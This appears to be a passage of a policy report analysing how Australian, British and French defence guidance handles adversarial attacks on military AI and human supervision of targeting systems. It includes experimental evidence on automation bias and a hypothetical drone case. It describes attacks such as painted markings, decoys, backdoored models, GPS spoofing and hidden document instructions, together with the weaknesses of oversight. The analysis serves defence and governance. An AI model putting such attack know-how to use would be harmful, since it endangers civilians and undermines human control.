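The drawback of asking questions is that almost any answer will do. One team might answer "How is AI controlled?" by promising that an officer will approve each strike. Another might spend a month finding out how often officers notice a false target. Both would have answered the question, and a senior official would have no standard for rejecting the first answer. A principle is vague too, but an official who must ensure that AI is "reliable and secure" has grounds to refuse a recogniser that anyone can fool with paint.

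The distinction is easy to miss, and in 2024 Taddeo and colleagues cited the report as an example of a national defence institution issuing AI ethics principles. The Australian Department of Defence later adopted five principles, including one on reliability and security, in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which do not list the Method among their related documents.

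## Australia: case studies and policy since the Method

Researchers have published two applications of the Method for Ethical AI in Defence, one to an imagined command system and one to a commercial product. People who helped write the Method took part in both, and neither publication reports a test attack. Australia has meanwhile developed its official policy without adopting the Method.

### The command and control study

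Gaetjens and colleagues were the first to formally apply the Method, in a joint project of the defence department, the prime minister's department and the Australian National University. They examined an imagined tactical system that lets one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles at once.

Their model was Allied IMPACT (AIM), a research system that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built together. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used AIM to manage 17 vehicles, which would usually need about four people each. The operator selects a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. Another module guides the operator through nine steps before a weapon is released. In the imagined version, software would also interpret the vehicles' sensor feeds, which people do in AIM, and monitor the operator's voice and eyes so that it could take over tasks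 if the operator was overloaded.

Only one person worked full-time on the study, for about eight weeks. Kate Devitt, the Method's lead author, co-wrote it, so its finding that the Method is "comprehensive and effective" is not independent.

### Intrusion and deception in the study

The governance appendix discusses attacks under resilience. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether an enemy who captured one vehicle could use it to attack the AI, and how anyone would discover that the system had been hacked. AIM had few protections against such attacks. The main one was that vehicles that lost contact would complete their mission and return to a set position. This is useful against jamming, but a vehicle that had received a forged order would also carry out that order.

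The trust appendix lists features that make an attack easier or more tempting. Several countries built AIM, so it is only as secure as the least secure partner. It is so complex that small changes to its data or code could cause serious errors for a long time before anyone noticed. A successful intruder might gain control of a whole fleet. According to the appendix, other complex military systems share most of these weaknesses, probably differing only in degree. The suggested defences include common security standards among the partners, records kept apart from the main system, and alarms that an intruder cannot switch off.

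These defences are suited to stopping an enemy who breaks into a network, but not one who disguises a lorry with paint. Such disguises become more dangerous once software replaces the person watching the sensor feeds. The study warns that a recogniser trained on Western buildings might misclassify those in the Middle East, but it does not consider an enemy who causes such errors on purpose. Its short passage on testing omits the adversarial scenarios that the Method suggests.

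Gaetjens and colleagues also wrote seven fictional scenarios, one of them about a cyberattack. The attack disables the system while one operator is managing 30 vehicles, a job that would normally take about 120 people. The operator has not practised manual control for months, and the engineers lack information about the parts that other countries built. Returning control to a person is a common fallback, but it fails here because no single person could do the work. The operator does know that something is wrong. None of the scenarios covers a hacked system that keeps running and feeds the operator false information.

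Another scenario, about conflicting information, is closer to deception. A ground robot finds toys and children's books in a building, and the system concludes that the occupants are probably children. Soldiers outside suspect that the occupants are enemy fighters and that someone planted the child seats in a parked car. The commander trusts the system, which gives no confidence rating, and orders tear gas. The occupants turn out to be fighters and inflict casualties. If they had left the toys deliberately, they would have manipulated the system without hacking anything. The study uses the case to examine how commanders should compare reports from machines and people. The scenario would also be a good test of how a system handles planted evidence.

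### Human control and the key findings

Like the Method, Gaetjens and colleagues question whether a human should always make the final decision, because advanced systems may test the limits of human understanding. They suggest sorting decisions by risk, so that those above a certain level would need human authorisation and the system could make the rest alone. They also ask whether many low-risk decisions might together become dangerous, and whether a person should step in after a certain number.

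This is more specific than the Method because the level of risk would determine the form of control. But the risk rating depends on the type of decision, not on test results, so choosing a vehicle's route might count as low-risk even after testers had learned how to falsify its position. A project could correct this by raising the rating after a successful attack, though the study does not propose doing so.

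The 2018 exercise also showed that human approval can fail without enemy interference. The module for authorising attacks failed to update during an engagement, and operators could not always tell which of several engagements it referred to. Another module gave details of an engagement that the authorisation module did not appear to have approved. An officer who approves strikes through such a display depends on it being correct. The planned monitoring of operators creates another vulnerability, because an enemy who overloaded the operator could make the system take more decisions by itself.

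The study makes three recommendations for the whole department: an accountability framework, better education and training, and a policy on data for AI. The training would teach operators and commanders how AI systems reach decisions and when to trust them. The study lists tampering among the risks to data, but none of its recommendations calls for tests against an enemy. Gaetjens and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have time to examine existing policies thoroughly, so those policies may already fill some of the gaps.

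They also suggest improvements to the Method, including a glossary, a guidebook for its tools and a three-point scale for choosing the topics that matter most to a project. Another suggestion is to make security a separate facet covering resilience, misuse and risks. A project team would then find most of the advice on attacks in one place.

### Athena AI

Roberson and colleagues describe Athena AI, a product that a company was already developing. The system recognises non-combatants, injured people, signs of surrender and protected symbols such as the red cross, and warns the operator that the person or object must not be attacked.

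The team began with fictional examples of difficult targeting decisions, written by a former military legal officer. Workshops with lawyers, philosophers and human-factors specialists then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months in light of the AI's performance, changes in the law and advice from experts on weapons reviews. The team also used a questionnaire called the Data Ethics Canvas to consider what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something. It entered the resulting risks in the Method's risk matrix and reviewed them at every project milestone.

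This work influenced both the product and its operator training. Operators learn when to trust the AI and when to check its information elsewhere. Developers can trace each neural network to its training data, its results on video not used in training, and any requirements it had to meet.

Roberson and colleagues do not include adversarial attack among the risks they describe. They do not reproduce the matrix, so the team may have considered attack without reporting it. The omission is still striking because the Method warns that enemies may misuse protected symbols. A pattern that hid a real red cross could also remove a warning the operator had come to rely on. The team asked about mislabelling and could have identified both cases by also asking who might cause it.

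The paper is not an outside evaluation either, because two of its six authors, Devitt and Jason Scholz, also wrote the Method, and another, Stephen Bornstein, worked for Athena AI. Four of the six belonged to the research centre that helped the company design the product's legal and ethical support. The project also shaped the Method, which adopted some of its techniques as tools. The case is reasonable evidence that a company can use the risk matrix throughout a real project, but it cannot show whether the matrix would reveal a weakness that an adversary could exploit. Roberson and colleagues think that wider use of such practices will require mandates, for instance in procurement and testing.

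### What governs Australian practice

The main public rules are the Article 36 duty to review new weapons and a departmental AI policy from March 2026. Australia also uses the "system of control" it presented in Geneva in 2019 to describe its arrangements for weapons.

| Text | Use of the Method | Force | Adversarial attack | Link between tests and human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of control paper, 2019 | None; it is older than the Method, which draws on it | Not binding | Absent from the titles of its nine stages | Testing comes before limits on use, but no result determines the limits |
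| Article 36 | None | Treaty obligation | Not mentioned | Test data inform the legal review |
| AI policy settings, 2026 | None | Internal policy with compulsory requirements | "Interference", which the policy does not define | A system's limitations guide the choice of control |

Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* lists the 2019 text as a working paper, submitted alongside an earlier Australian one. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, explains the 2019 text's reasoning with the example of a soldier's rifle. Before the soldier fires, the government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have checked its performance, instructors have taught the soldier its limits, and commanders have ruled on when to use it. People would control an autonomous weapon through a similar series of decisions. On this view, a weapon could lawfully attack without anyone intervening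 after its deployment.

Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, considers this a useful framework that still lacks standards. Reviewers can count how often a bullet hits its target at a given range. For an autonomous weapon, they must also judge whether the software identifies permitted targets well enough, and whether it will abort the strike if something else enters the danger area. Someone has to decide what "well enough" means. Sanders does not discuss manipulation, but her objection applies especially to it, because testing a weapon against a standard based on ordinary scenes would reveal little about how it would respond to the painted lorry.

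She also wants clear rules on how limits set at one stage bind people at later stages. Without such rules, each group might assume that legal compliance was someone else's responsibility.

### Weapons reviews

Australia's defence department reviews new and materially modified weapons before acquiring and using them, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, a chapter of an inquiry report. The department told the inquiry that it will not deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully. As in Britain and France, an enemy's discovery of a new way to trick a weapon would not clearly trigger another review, because the discovery does not modify the weapon.

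A different legal duty may help turn test results into restrictions on use. Devitt and Copeland write that users of an autonomous weapon must be reasonably confident about how it will behave before they deploy it. A commander who knew that the enemy could make the weapon strike civilian lorries, and who had no defence against this, would struggle to claim such confidence. For a test result to have this effect, someone would have to tell the commander about it.

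Roberson and colleagues report that reviews typically happen late in procurement, when there is little chance to rework the design, and recommend starting them during early development. *Holding autonomy to account*, a study of legal standards for autonomous weapons, adds that current state practice does not appear suited to autonomous functions, and that systems that may change by themselves are hard to test. Outsiders cannot easily tell how Australia handles these problems. The Australian Human Rights Commission complained to the inquiry that states need not disclose the outcome of their reviews.

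Manipulation came up only briefly at the inquiry. The research organisation RAND Australia warned that people's tendency to trust machines too much could amplify the effects of interference by a malicious actor. The parliamentary subcommittee was satisfied that existing law could regulate AI in weapons. It said the department would still need to develop test and evaluation frameworks to verify systems before they enter service, but did not specify tests against an adversary.

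The department also told the Australian Parliament that its forthcoming AI policy drew on Australia's civilian ethics framework, the policy of the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence agency), and the policies of allies including Britain and the United States. The inquiry's account of these sources does not include the Method.

### The 2026 policy settings

The policy appeared in March 2026, and Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported its release on the 19th. The policy covers all AI that the department and the armed forces use, from research to decommissioning, in offices as well as in combat. The Australian Signals Directorate follows its own framework.

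The policy's principle on reliability and security requires AI to perform reliably in well-defined uses, "with resilience to change or interference". The Australian Department of Defence does not define interference, which could cover jamming, poisoned data and the painted lorry, but also an accidental radio fault. The policy separately requires "robust Test and Evaluation" as one of its control measures. A careful project team would conclude that it should test for hostile interference, but the policy does not expressly require a test attack or set a pass mark.

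Its treatment of human control is more precise. At each stage of its life, every system must have an Accountable Officer, a named official answerable for it. This officer must ensure the system has an appropriate "control model", an arrangement for how people interact with the AI and control it. The system's purpose, capabilities and limitations guide the choice of model. A successful test attack reveals a limitation, so it should influence how people control the system. None of the Method's tools makes this connection so directly.

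The officer must also document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and explain them to the next Accountable Officer before handing over. The explanation must include the control model's own limitations. For example, an officer who relies on an analyst to check a recogniser's reports should tell their successor that this check does not cover hidden vehicles.

The policy leaves much to the officer's judgement. It sets no minimum level of human involvement, and its examples of control models include teams of machines as well as direct human oversight. The officer is not obliged to tighten control or withdraw the system, whatever the test results. The duty to pass on limitations applies at a handover, so only the policy's general requirement for "appropriate reporting" would cover a weakness found a week later.

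Detailed guidance might settle some of these points, and the Australian Department of Defence's AI centre is responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance. In April 2026, however, the department's *Artificial intelligence* web page listed the policy settings as its only resource, and a web search found no other public defence-wide text on AI. No public defence-wide text therefore appears to adopt the Method, require adversarial testing or link a particular test result to a particular level of human control. Restricted instructions or texts published later in the year may do so.

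### The language of trust

The Method treats trust as a facet of ethical AI, and the 2026 policy calls public trust critical to gaining the technology's benefits. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of British, American and Australian defence documents, criticises such language, arguing that talk of trust and ethics helps armed forces adopt autonomous systems while pushing political questions aside. Officials discuss how to make a weapon trustworthy but say much less about whom they will use it against and why.

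The argument builds on Maja Zehfuss's view that appeals to ethics have helped to legitimise war rather than restrain it. Many passages in the documents support the narrower claim about adoption. In its strategy for responsible AI, the Pentagon values trust because it "enables rapid adoption" of new technology. Britain's Defence AI Strategy says trust enables any large-scale use of AI. The Australian Navy writes that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as though their trustworthiness were already certain.

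The study concentrates on documents that prominently use the language of trust, so it can show how officials use the word "trust", but not how much the word influences their decisions compared with cost, speed or fear of falling behind.

British policy aims for "justified trust", based on evidence that a system works as intended. Under American guidance, trust should be proportionate to a system's capabilities. The Australian Navy wants test and evaluation methods adapted to autonomous systems, and the Australian Army wants users to be able to trust machines to work in contested environments, including where networks are limited. Gaetjens and colleagues likewise distinguish a trustworthy system from one that people happen to trust, and warn that commanders may trust AI too much as well as too little.

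This answer is convincing only if evidence can reduce trust. When testers show that paint can fool a recogniser, an organisation that wants justified trust should tell its crews and restrict the system's use. One that mainly wants adoption has a reason to treat the result as a problem with the crews' confidence and reassure them instead. Even honest testing would not answer the study's larger objection, since a recogniser that nobody can fool could still be used in an unjust war.

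## Whether human supervisors catch manipulated systems

Britain, France and Australia all rely on people to notice when an AI system has gone wrong. JSP 936 recommends expert checks on important outputs, the French committee wants soldiers to learn when to take back control, and Australia's 2026 policy makes a named official responsible for how people control each system. Experiments only partly support this reliance. People reject a good deal of bad advice from machines, but their success depends heavily on what other information they have. Most experiments have also tested people against ordinary errors rather than deliberate attempts to fool them.

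### What a supervisor needs

Boardman and McNeish work at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, but their paper, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, is not ministry policy. It describes six dimensions of human control. A person needs freedom to choose between actions, a means of changing the system's behaviour, and time to decide. They also need to understand the situation, understand the state of the system, and be able to predict what it will do. Someone who lacks time, understanding or influence has only "nominal" control.

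Against manipulation, these needs reduce to four conditions. The supervisor must have information that does not come only from the attacked system, enough time to use it, knowledge of how the system fails, and a working means of stopping it. Let *i*, *t*, *k* and *s* be the probabilities that these conditions hold, each given that the earlier ones do. The chance *c* that the supervisor stops the attack is then at most:

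$$c \le i\,t\,k\,s$$

If each probability is 0.9, *c* is at most 0.66. An opponent has to break only one of the four conditions.

A fictional case from the European Defence Agency shows how a team can have independent information about a drone but be unable to stop it. A drone operator is attacking an armoured vehicle when she loses the video link, and the drone completes its approach by itself. She cannot abort the attack, and she may not know whether the link failed because of jamming, distance or a fault. She learns the outcome only because a teammate is watching pictures from a second drone.

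Boardman and McNeish accept that jamming, speed or the number of systems can make live supervision impossible, and that limits set beforehand may then be the only feasible control.

### Experiments on ordinary errors

The largest experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, France and Australia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

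Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations. Their background in AI made a modest difference. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among beginners.

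These figures measure willingness to switch, and switching is sensible when the advice is right. The participants also had little skill of their own to rely on, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. The results therefore apply more to novices than to trained image analysts.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI contradicted their first answer in these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and members of the public in 9.0 per cent.

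Both shares understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues considered only wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it cannot establish that military education made the difference, since the two surveys took place three years apart. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raises no alert, as when a pattern hides a vehicle from it.

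People did much worse when they could not look at the evidence again. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. Each participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot then gave a random opinion, and the participant decided again.

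In two experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who were contradicted by a robot reversed their identification in 58.3 and 67.3 per cent of cases respectively. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. The experiments did not imitate real military procedures or recruit military personnel, so the percentages do not predict how a strike cell would behave. But an officer who sees only a label and a map reference is in a similar position to the participants, because neither has anything left to check.

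Expertise makes people less likely to accept an AI's wrong suggestions, but does not eliminate the problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

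### From random errors to chosen ones

An opponent can make errors more harmful than chance would. In the first of Holbrook's experiments, the robot's random advice sometimes corrected a mistake. Suppose that an attacker had made the advice wrong every time. The robot would then have contradicted every correct answer and confirmed every incorrect one. If participants had reversed their answers at the same average rate, their final accuracy would have been about:

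$$0.721 \times (1-0.583) \approx 0.30$$

The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because participants whose first answer was right were less willing to change it. Even so, this tendency to defer does far more damage when an adversary chooses the system's errors.

The mammogram experiment is relevant to data poisoning because the readers first saw the system succeed. A recogniser with a backdoor also works well until the enemy's mark appears, and by then its crew may have months of good experience with it. Results on ordinary errors therefore apply better to attacks that produce a plausible wrong answer and leave no visible trace than to attacks that people can see, such as a garish sheet on a lorry.

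### Workload, warnings and displayed confidence

People who know about an attack may still lack the time to act on that knowledge. In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), 40 US Air Force officers and cadets directed aircraft in a simulated air battle. Half of them read that an information attack had disabled the system earlier and that its recommendations might be unreliable. Half had about two and a half times as many aircraft to handle as the others.

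Daly found that people who trusted the system more used it more. A heavy workload appeared to weaken this link, which fits his prediction that busy operators would keep using automation they distrusted. The evidence is modest because each of the four groups had only ten people and the system is more than 20 years old. The study also measured how often participants accepted recommendations, not whether they could identify false ones.

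In the nine-country experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in harder rounds. These rounds had both shorter deadlines and more obscured aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

General warnings have a limited effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants classified images made of dark and light cells with the help of a simulated AI. When the AI gave wrong advice, participants who had been warned made errors 32 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for those who had not. Participants without AI help made errors on only 4 per cent of the same images. The warning did more in a second phase, where the error rates were 15 per cent with it and 24 per cent without. Stating in a manual that the recogniser can be wrong is therefore a weak defence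 at the moment of decision.

Information about testing can influence people more usefully. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. That is reasonable if the description is accurate. But a military image-recognition system may have passed extensive tests on clean photographs and none against printed patterns designed to fool it. Its crew could then read a truthful description of the testing and trust the system too much in the conditions where an enemy would attack it.

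Tiredness makes people's confidence a less reliable sign that they are right. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that fatigued participants in a military task of detecting undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms. Software that pointed out possible targets did not help alert participants detect or classify them better.

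### Tests with deliberate deception

The clearest evidence on manipulated images comes from medicine. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used software to add signs of cancer to normal mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. After these changes, a diagnostic AI misclassified 69.1 per cent of the cases it had originally classified correctly.

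Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or fake, and half of the images were fake. They next studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, without further explanation, and took a second test on new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted before training | Fakes spotted after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
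| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training clearly helped two readers to spot fakes, though one of them also became much worse at recognising real images. The least experienced reader spotted fewer fakes after training. Spending longer on the images did not reliably help, since two of the slowest readers were among the least accurate.

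These readers' only task was to look for fakes, an advantage a drone crew would lack, but they could not consult a patient's history or earlier scans. The experiment shows that even specialists cannot reliably detect a well-altered picture by looking carefully. It does not measure whether a confident wrong answer from the AI would have made them less suspicious, because Zhou and colleagues did not show them its diagnosis.

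Aviation offers a better model for testing crews. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots through three simulated flights with forged navigation data. The false readings could lead a pilot towards the wrong airport or runway, or suggest an engine failure. Other instruments, a map display or the view outside still gave correct information. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, how quickly they reacted and what they thought was wrong.

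This design separates the question of whether independent evidence exists from the question of whether people use it under pressure, which military guidance tends to merge. Before the flights, the students rated their confidence in satellite navigation at 4.78 out of 6. The most advanced students tended to be the most confident, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Durieux and colleagues note that research on forged signals has concentrated on technical detection and often neglected the pilot.

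### Attacks that people resist

People can do better than machines when an attack exploits a weakness that human vision does not share. Zhou and colleagues point out that sticker-like patches on medical images are often obvious. If an attacker adds noise too faint to see, a specialist may still catch the error because the AI's diagnosis does not match the visible tissue. The attack by Zhou and colleagues was harder to catch because it changed how the tissue looked in the image.

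Wavell Room's *Trust in AI for Operations*, by Advai's Ben Fawcett, describes a similar failure in a US Marine Corps exercise. A camera system meant to detect people missed soldiers who approached it in crude disguises, including a cardboard box. A sentry watching the same pictures would probably have found a moving box suspicious, which is why it can be valuable for a human to check the original picture. Fawcett thinks the system was almost certainly a basic prototype, so the exercise is not evidence that current detectors fail so easily.

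A person's ability to see through a disguise helps only if that person looks at the picture. The Marines' system was meant to reduce the number of people guarding a base, and France's DeMAIA exists because crews cannot watch six cameras at once. If software selects the pictures that people check, they are unlikely to catch a disguise in the pictures it leaves out.

Decoys are designed to look like real targets, so an officer who studies a good photograph of an inflatable tank may approve the strike with more confidence than before. A second camera viewing the same side would add little, but a radar or an observer at another angle might reveal the deception, unless the decoy also imitates what they detect.

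### When suspicion makes people reject correct outputs

An enemy can also benefit if operators place too little trust in a system that works properly. Fawcett warns that fear of manipulation may lead people to second-guess or ignore correct results. His company sells tools for making AI more robust, but the experiments give his concern some support. In the West Point study, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the trials in which the AI contradicted them, and members of the public did so in 45.1 per cent. Some participants may have been confident in their own answers, so these figures do not measure distrust alone.

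Kahn and colleagues also cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to them, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but more human intervention made the outcome worse because the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that result with its own mistaken judgement.

False alarms become a serious problem when attacks are rare. The best detector of fakes among the five radiologists spotted 71 per cent of them before training and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of real images. If one image in 1,000 is fake, the share of her alarms that are justified is:

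$$\frac{0.001\times0.71}{0.001\times0.71+0.999\times0.06}\approx0.012$$

About 84 of every 85 alarms would be false. If one image in ten were fake, more than half of the alarms would be correct. Intelligence about whether the enemy is using a technique can therefore improve a crew's decisions even if the crew gets no better at spotting it.

Switching the AI off after a suspected attack may do more harm than good. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct AI feedback raised accuracy in reading X-rays by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. On those averages, feedback would improve overall accuracy if it was right more than about 26 per cent of the time. Among students, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6, so feedback would have to be right more than about 42 per cent of the time.

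This calculation counts every error equally, but an attacker might corrupt only the 5 per cent of a recogniser's reports that concern one convoy, or make the system identify an ambulance as a target. This supports the French committee's advice to vary the level of automation by function. A suspect recogniser may still help people decide where to look, even if nobody should fire based on its reports alone.

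### Matching human control to the attack

The experiments and the way each attack works suggest the following matches between attacks and forms of human control, although researchers have not tested most of them with military crews.

| Attack | Human control most likely to help | Main weakness to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern hides a vehicle from the recogniser | A person who searches the original pictures, or a different kind of sensor | Approval of strikes, because no request appears |
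| A marking makes a lorry look like a target to the software | Approval by someone who sees the picture and has time to study it | A display that shows only the software's label |
| A realistic decoy | A second source that measures something else, and limits on where weapons may strike | Another look at the same picture |
| A poisoned model with a backdoor | Comparison with other sources, and authority to withdraw the model after suspicious reports | Trust based on the model's past success |
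| A forged navigation signal | Instruments that do not depend on the signal, and a working way to abort | A boundary that relies on the forged position |
| A jammed control link | Limits and cautious fallback behaviour set before launch | A plan that needs the operator to step in |
| A hidden instruction in a document | A reader who compares the summary with the original documents | Judging the summary by how fluent it is |

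*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends testing a human in the loop as a security control, because its strength depends on factors such as workload, independent evidence and the operator's ability to challenge the AI. Such a trial has to be large enough to support the claim. If officers catch all of 20 independent false targets, the lowest catch rate *c* still consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is:

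$$c^{20}=0.05,\qquad c\approx0.86$$

If a British team assumed that its officer would catch 95 per cent of false targets, the officer would have to catch 59 in a row in a trial to justify that figure. The result would apply only to the kind of deception, workload and equipment used in that trial.

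## One security weakness under the three sets of guidance

In this hypothetical case, an army is about to bring an armed drone into service. The drone's recogniser labels vehicles as military or civilian, and the drone has two modes. In approval mode, an officer looks at a picture of each vehicle labelled military and accepts or rejects the label before any strike. In automatic mode, the drone strikes every vehicle labelled military within an area and period that a commander has set. In ordinary tests, the recogniser wrongly labels 1 per cent of civilian lorries as military. When a tester paints a particular marking on the lorries, the figure rises to 30 per cent. An enemy who learned of the marking could use it to draw fire onto civilians.

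### How many wrong labels survive

Let *N* be the number of civilian lorries that the drone sees, *f* the share that it wrongly labels as military, and *d* the share of those false labels that the officer rejects. The expected number of wrong labels that survive review is:

$$W = N \times f \times (1-d)$$

| Situation | *f* | *d* | Wrong labels that survive, per 1,000 lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marking, careful officer | 1% | 90% | 1 |
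| No marking, automatic mode | 1% | 0 | 10 |
| Marking, careful officer | 30% | 90% | 30 |
| Marking, hurried officer | 30% | 50% | 150 |
| Marking, automatic mode | 30% | 0 | 300 |

The bottom three rows cover the case where the enemy has marked every lorry. If the enemy had marked only one in ten, about four wrong labels would get past a careful officer.

The attack can also make the officer less reliable by causing them to rush. Suppose the district contains 50 real military vehicles and the recogniser finds them all. Without the marking, the officer has 60 labels to check, which takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each. With the marking, there are 350 labels, which take almost two hours to check at the same pace. The extra labels might warn the officer that something is wrong, but they might also lead to quicker and worse decisions.

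More careful review alone could hardly undo the damage. To reduce the result from 30 back to 1, the officer would have to reject 99.67 per cent of false labels. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence, officers would need to reject 898 independent false labels in a row.

Neither test rate sets a limit on what a new attack could do. The testers tried a set of markings *T*, which is only part of the set *A* that an enemy could use. If *f(a)* is the false-label rate under marking *a*, then:

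$$\max_{a\in A} f(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a\in T} f(a) = 0.30$$

The best attack can therefore achieve at least 30 per cent, apart from sampling error. A marking that fooled the recogniser every time would get 100 wrong labels past the careful officer and 500 past the hurried one.

Retraining the recogniser on marked lorries may fix only the errors caused by that marking. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that repeated tuning for a narrow set of conditions can make a military model fit its validation setting too closely and perform worse elsewhere. They are discussing terrain and climate, but the same could happen with paint. For example, the retrained model might mislabel 2 per cent of lorries with the old marking and 40 per cent with a slightly different one.

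### Where the finding goes

In the table, the British answers come from JSP 936 and the French ones from the defence ethics committee's opinions. The Australian answers come from the Method for Ethical AI in Defence and the defence department's 2026 policy settings.

| Question | Britain | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told? | The risk owner | Nobody is bound to report it; the committee advises recording errors found in tests | The Method requires no report; under the 2026 policy, the Accountable Officer must document the limitation and explain it to any successor |
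| What must change? | No particular feature, but the risk owner must manage the risk, and the MoD must not use AI that is too uncertain to assure | Nothing by order; on the committee's advice, the automatic mode stays out of service if it lacks the SALIA guarantees | No particular feature, but the control model must be appropriate |
| What may change? | Limits on use, division of tasks, sensors, risk rating | Framework of use, automation of each function | Control model, actions in the risk matrix |
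| Who decides? | An official or committee whose seniority depends on the residual risk | The head of the armed service on entry into service; commanders on each mission | The Accountable Officer |
| Does human approval of each strike become compulsory? | No | No | No |

Britain has the firmest duty to report the marking, and the report may have to reach the crews as well as the risk owner. Paragraph 6 of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires risk owners who face considerable uncertainty, for example in a fast-changing operating environment, to understand it and to communicate the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. The marking creates a similar uncertainty, because nobody knows how well the next marking will work.

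If the British team retrains the recogniser, it must test both old and new behaviour, in case the model has become worse at something it used to do well. It must also involve users in the testing, so officers will work with the new version before it enters service, but the team does not have to show them marked lorries. Under the directive, it is also essential that training cover edge cases that put the crew and the machine under stress and make them fall back on other ways of working. An exercise with a convoy of marked lorries would be a good way to do this.

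French advice gives commanders a different reason to read the test report. In its 2021 opinion, the Defence Ethics Committee said that if an automatic weapon destroyed a non-hostile aircraft, questions would arise about whether the people who deployed it knew of the potential error and whether its designers had documented the risk. If the drone killed a lorry driver, the answers to both questions would be in the report on the marking, and a commander who had never seen it would be in a difficult position.

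The same opinion comes close to linking test results with restrictions. In R10, the Comité d'éthique de la défense recommends that doctrine specify the conditions and limits of a weapon's use based on technical and operational performance criteria, along with ethical considerations. A staff officer could cite R10 to exclude roads from the drone's framework of use because 30 per cent of marked lorries receive a false label. But the committee gives no performance threshold for such a limit, and it does not mention performance under attack.

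In Australia, the risk matrix would assign the problem to a named person but would not help that person decide whether 30 per cent is too much. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, similarly find that the Method as a whole gives less specific guidance than accountable decision-makers need and does not specify the wider process that would make its results repeatable. Two Australian teams could therefore find the same marking and reach opposite decisions without either misusing the Method. The 2026 policy, published after this criticism, made responsibility clearer, but it gives no figure either.

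### The case for a fixed link

A government could remove this discretion by, for example, banning automatic strikes by any drone that mislabels more than 5 per cent of civilian vehicles as military under adversarial attack. The hypothetical drone would exceed that limit, so an officer would have to approve every strike.

The main advantage is that everyone could predict the decision and check it afterwards. A supplier would know the required performance before designing the drone. An auditor could tell whether the army had followed the rule from just the test report and the drone's settings. Without such a rule, the auditor can check that someone considered the marking, but can hardly show that the decision was wrong.

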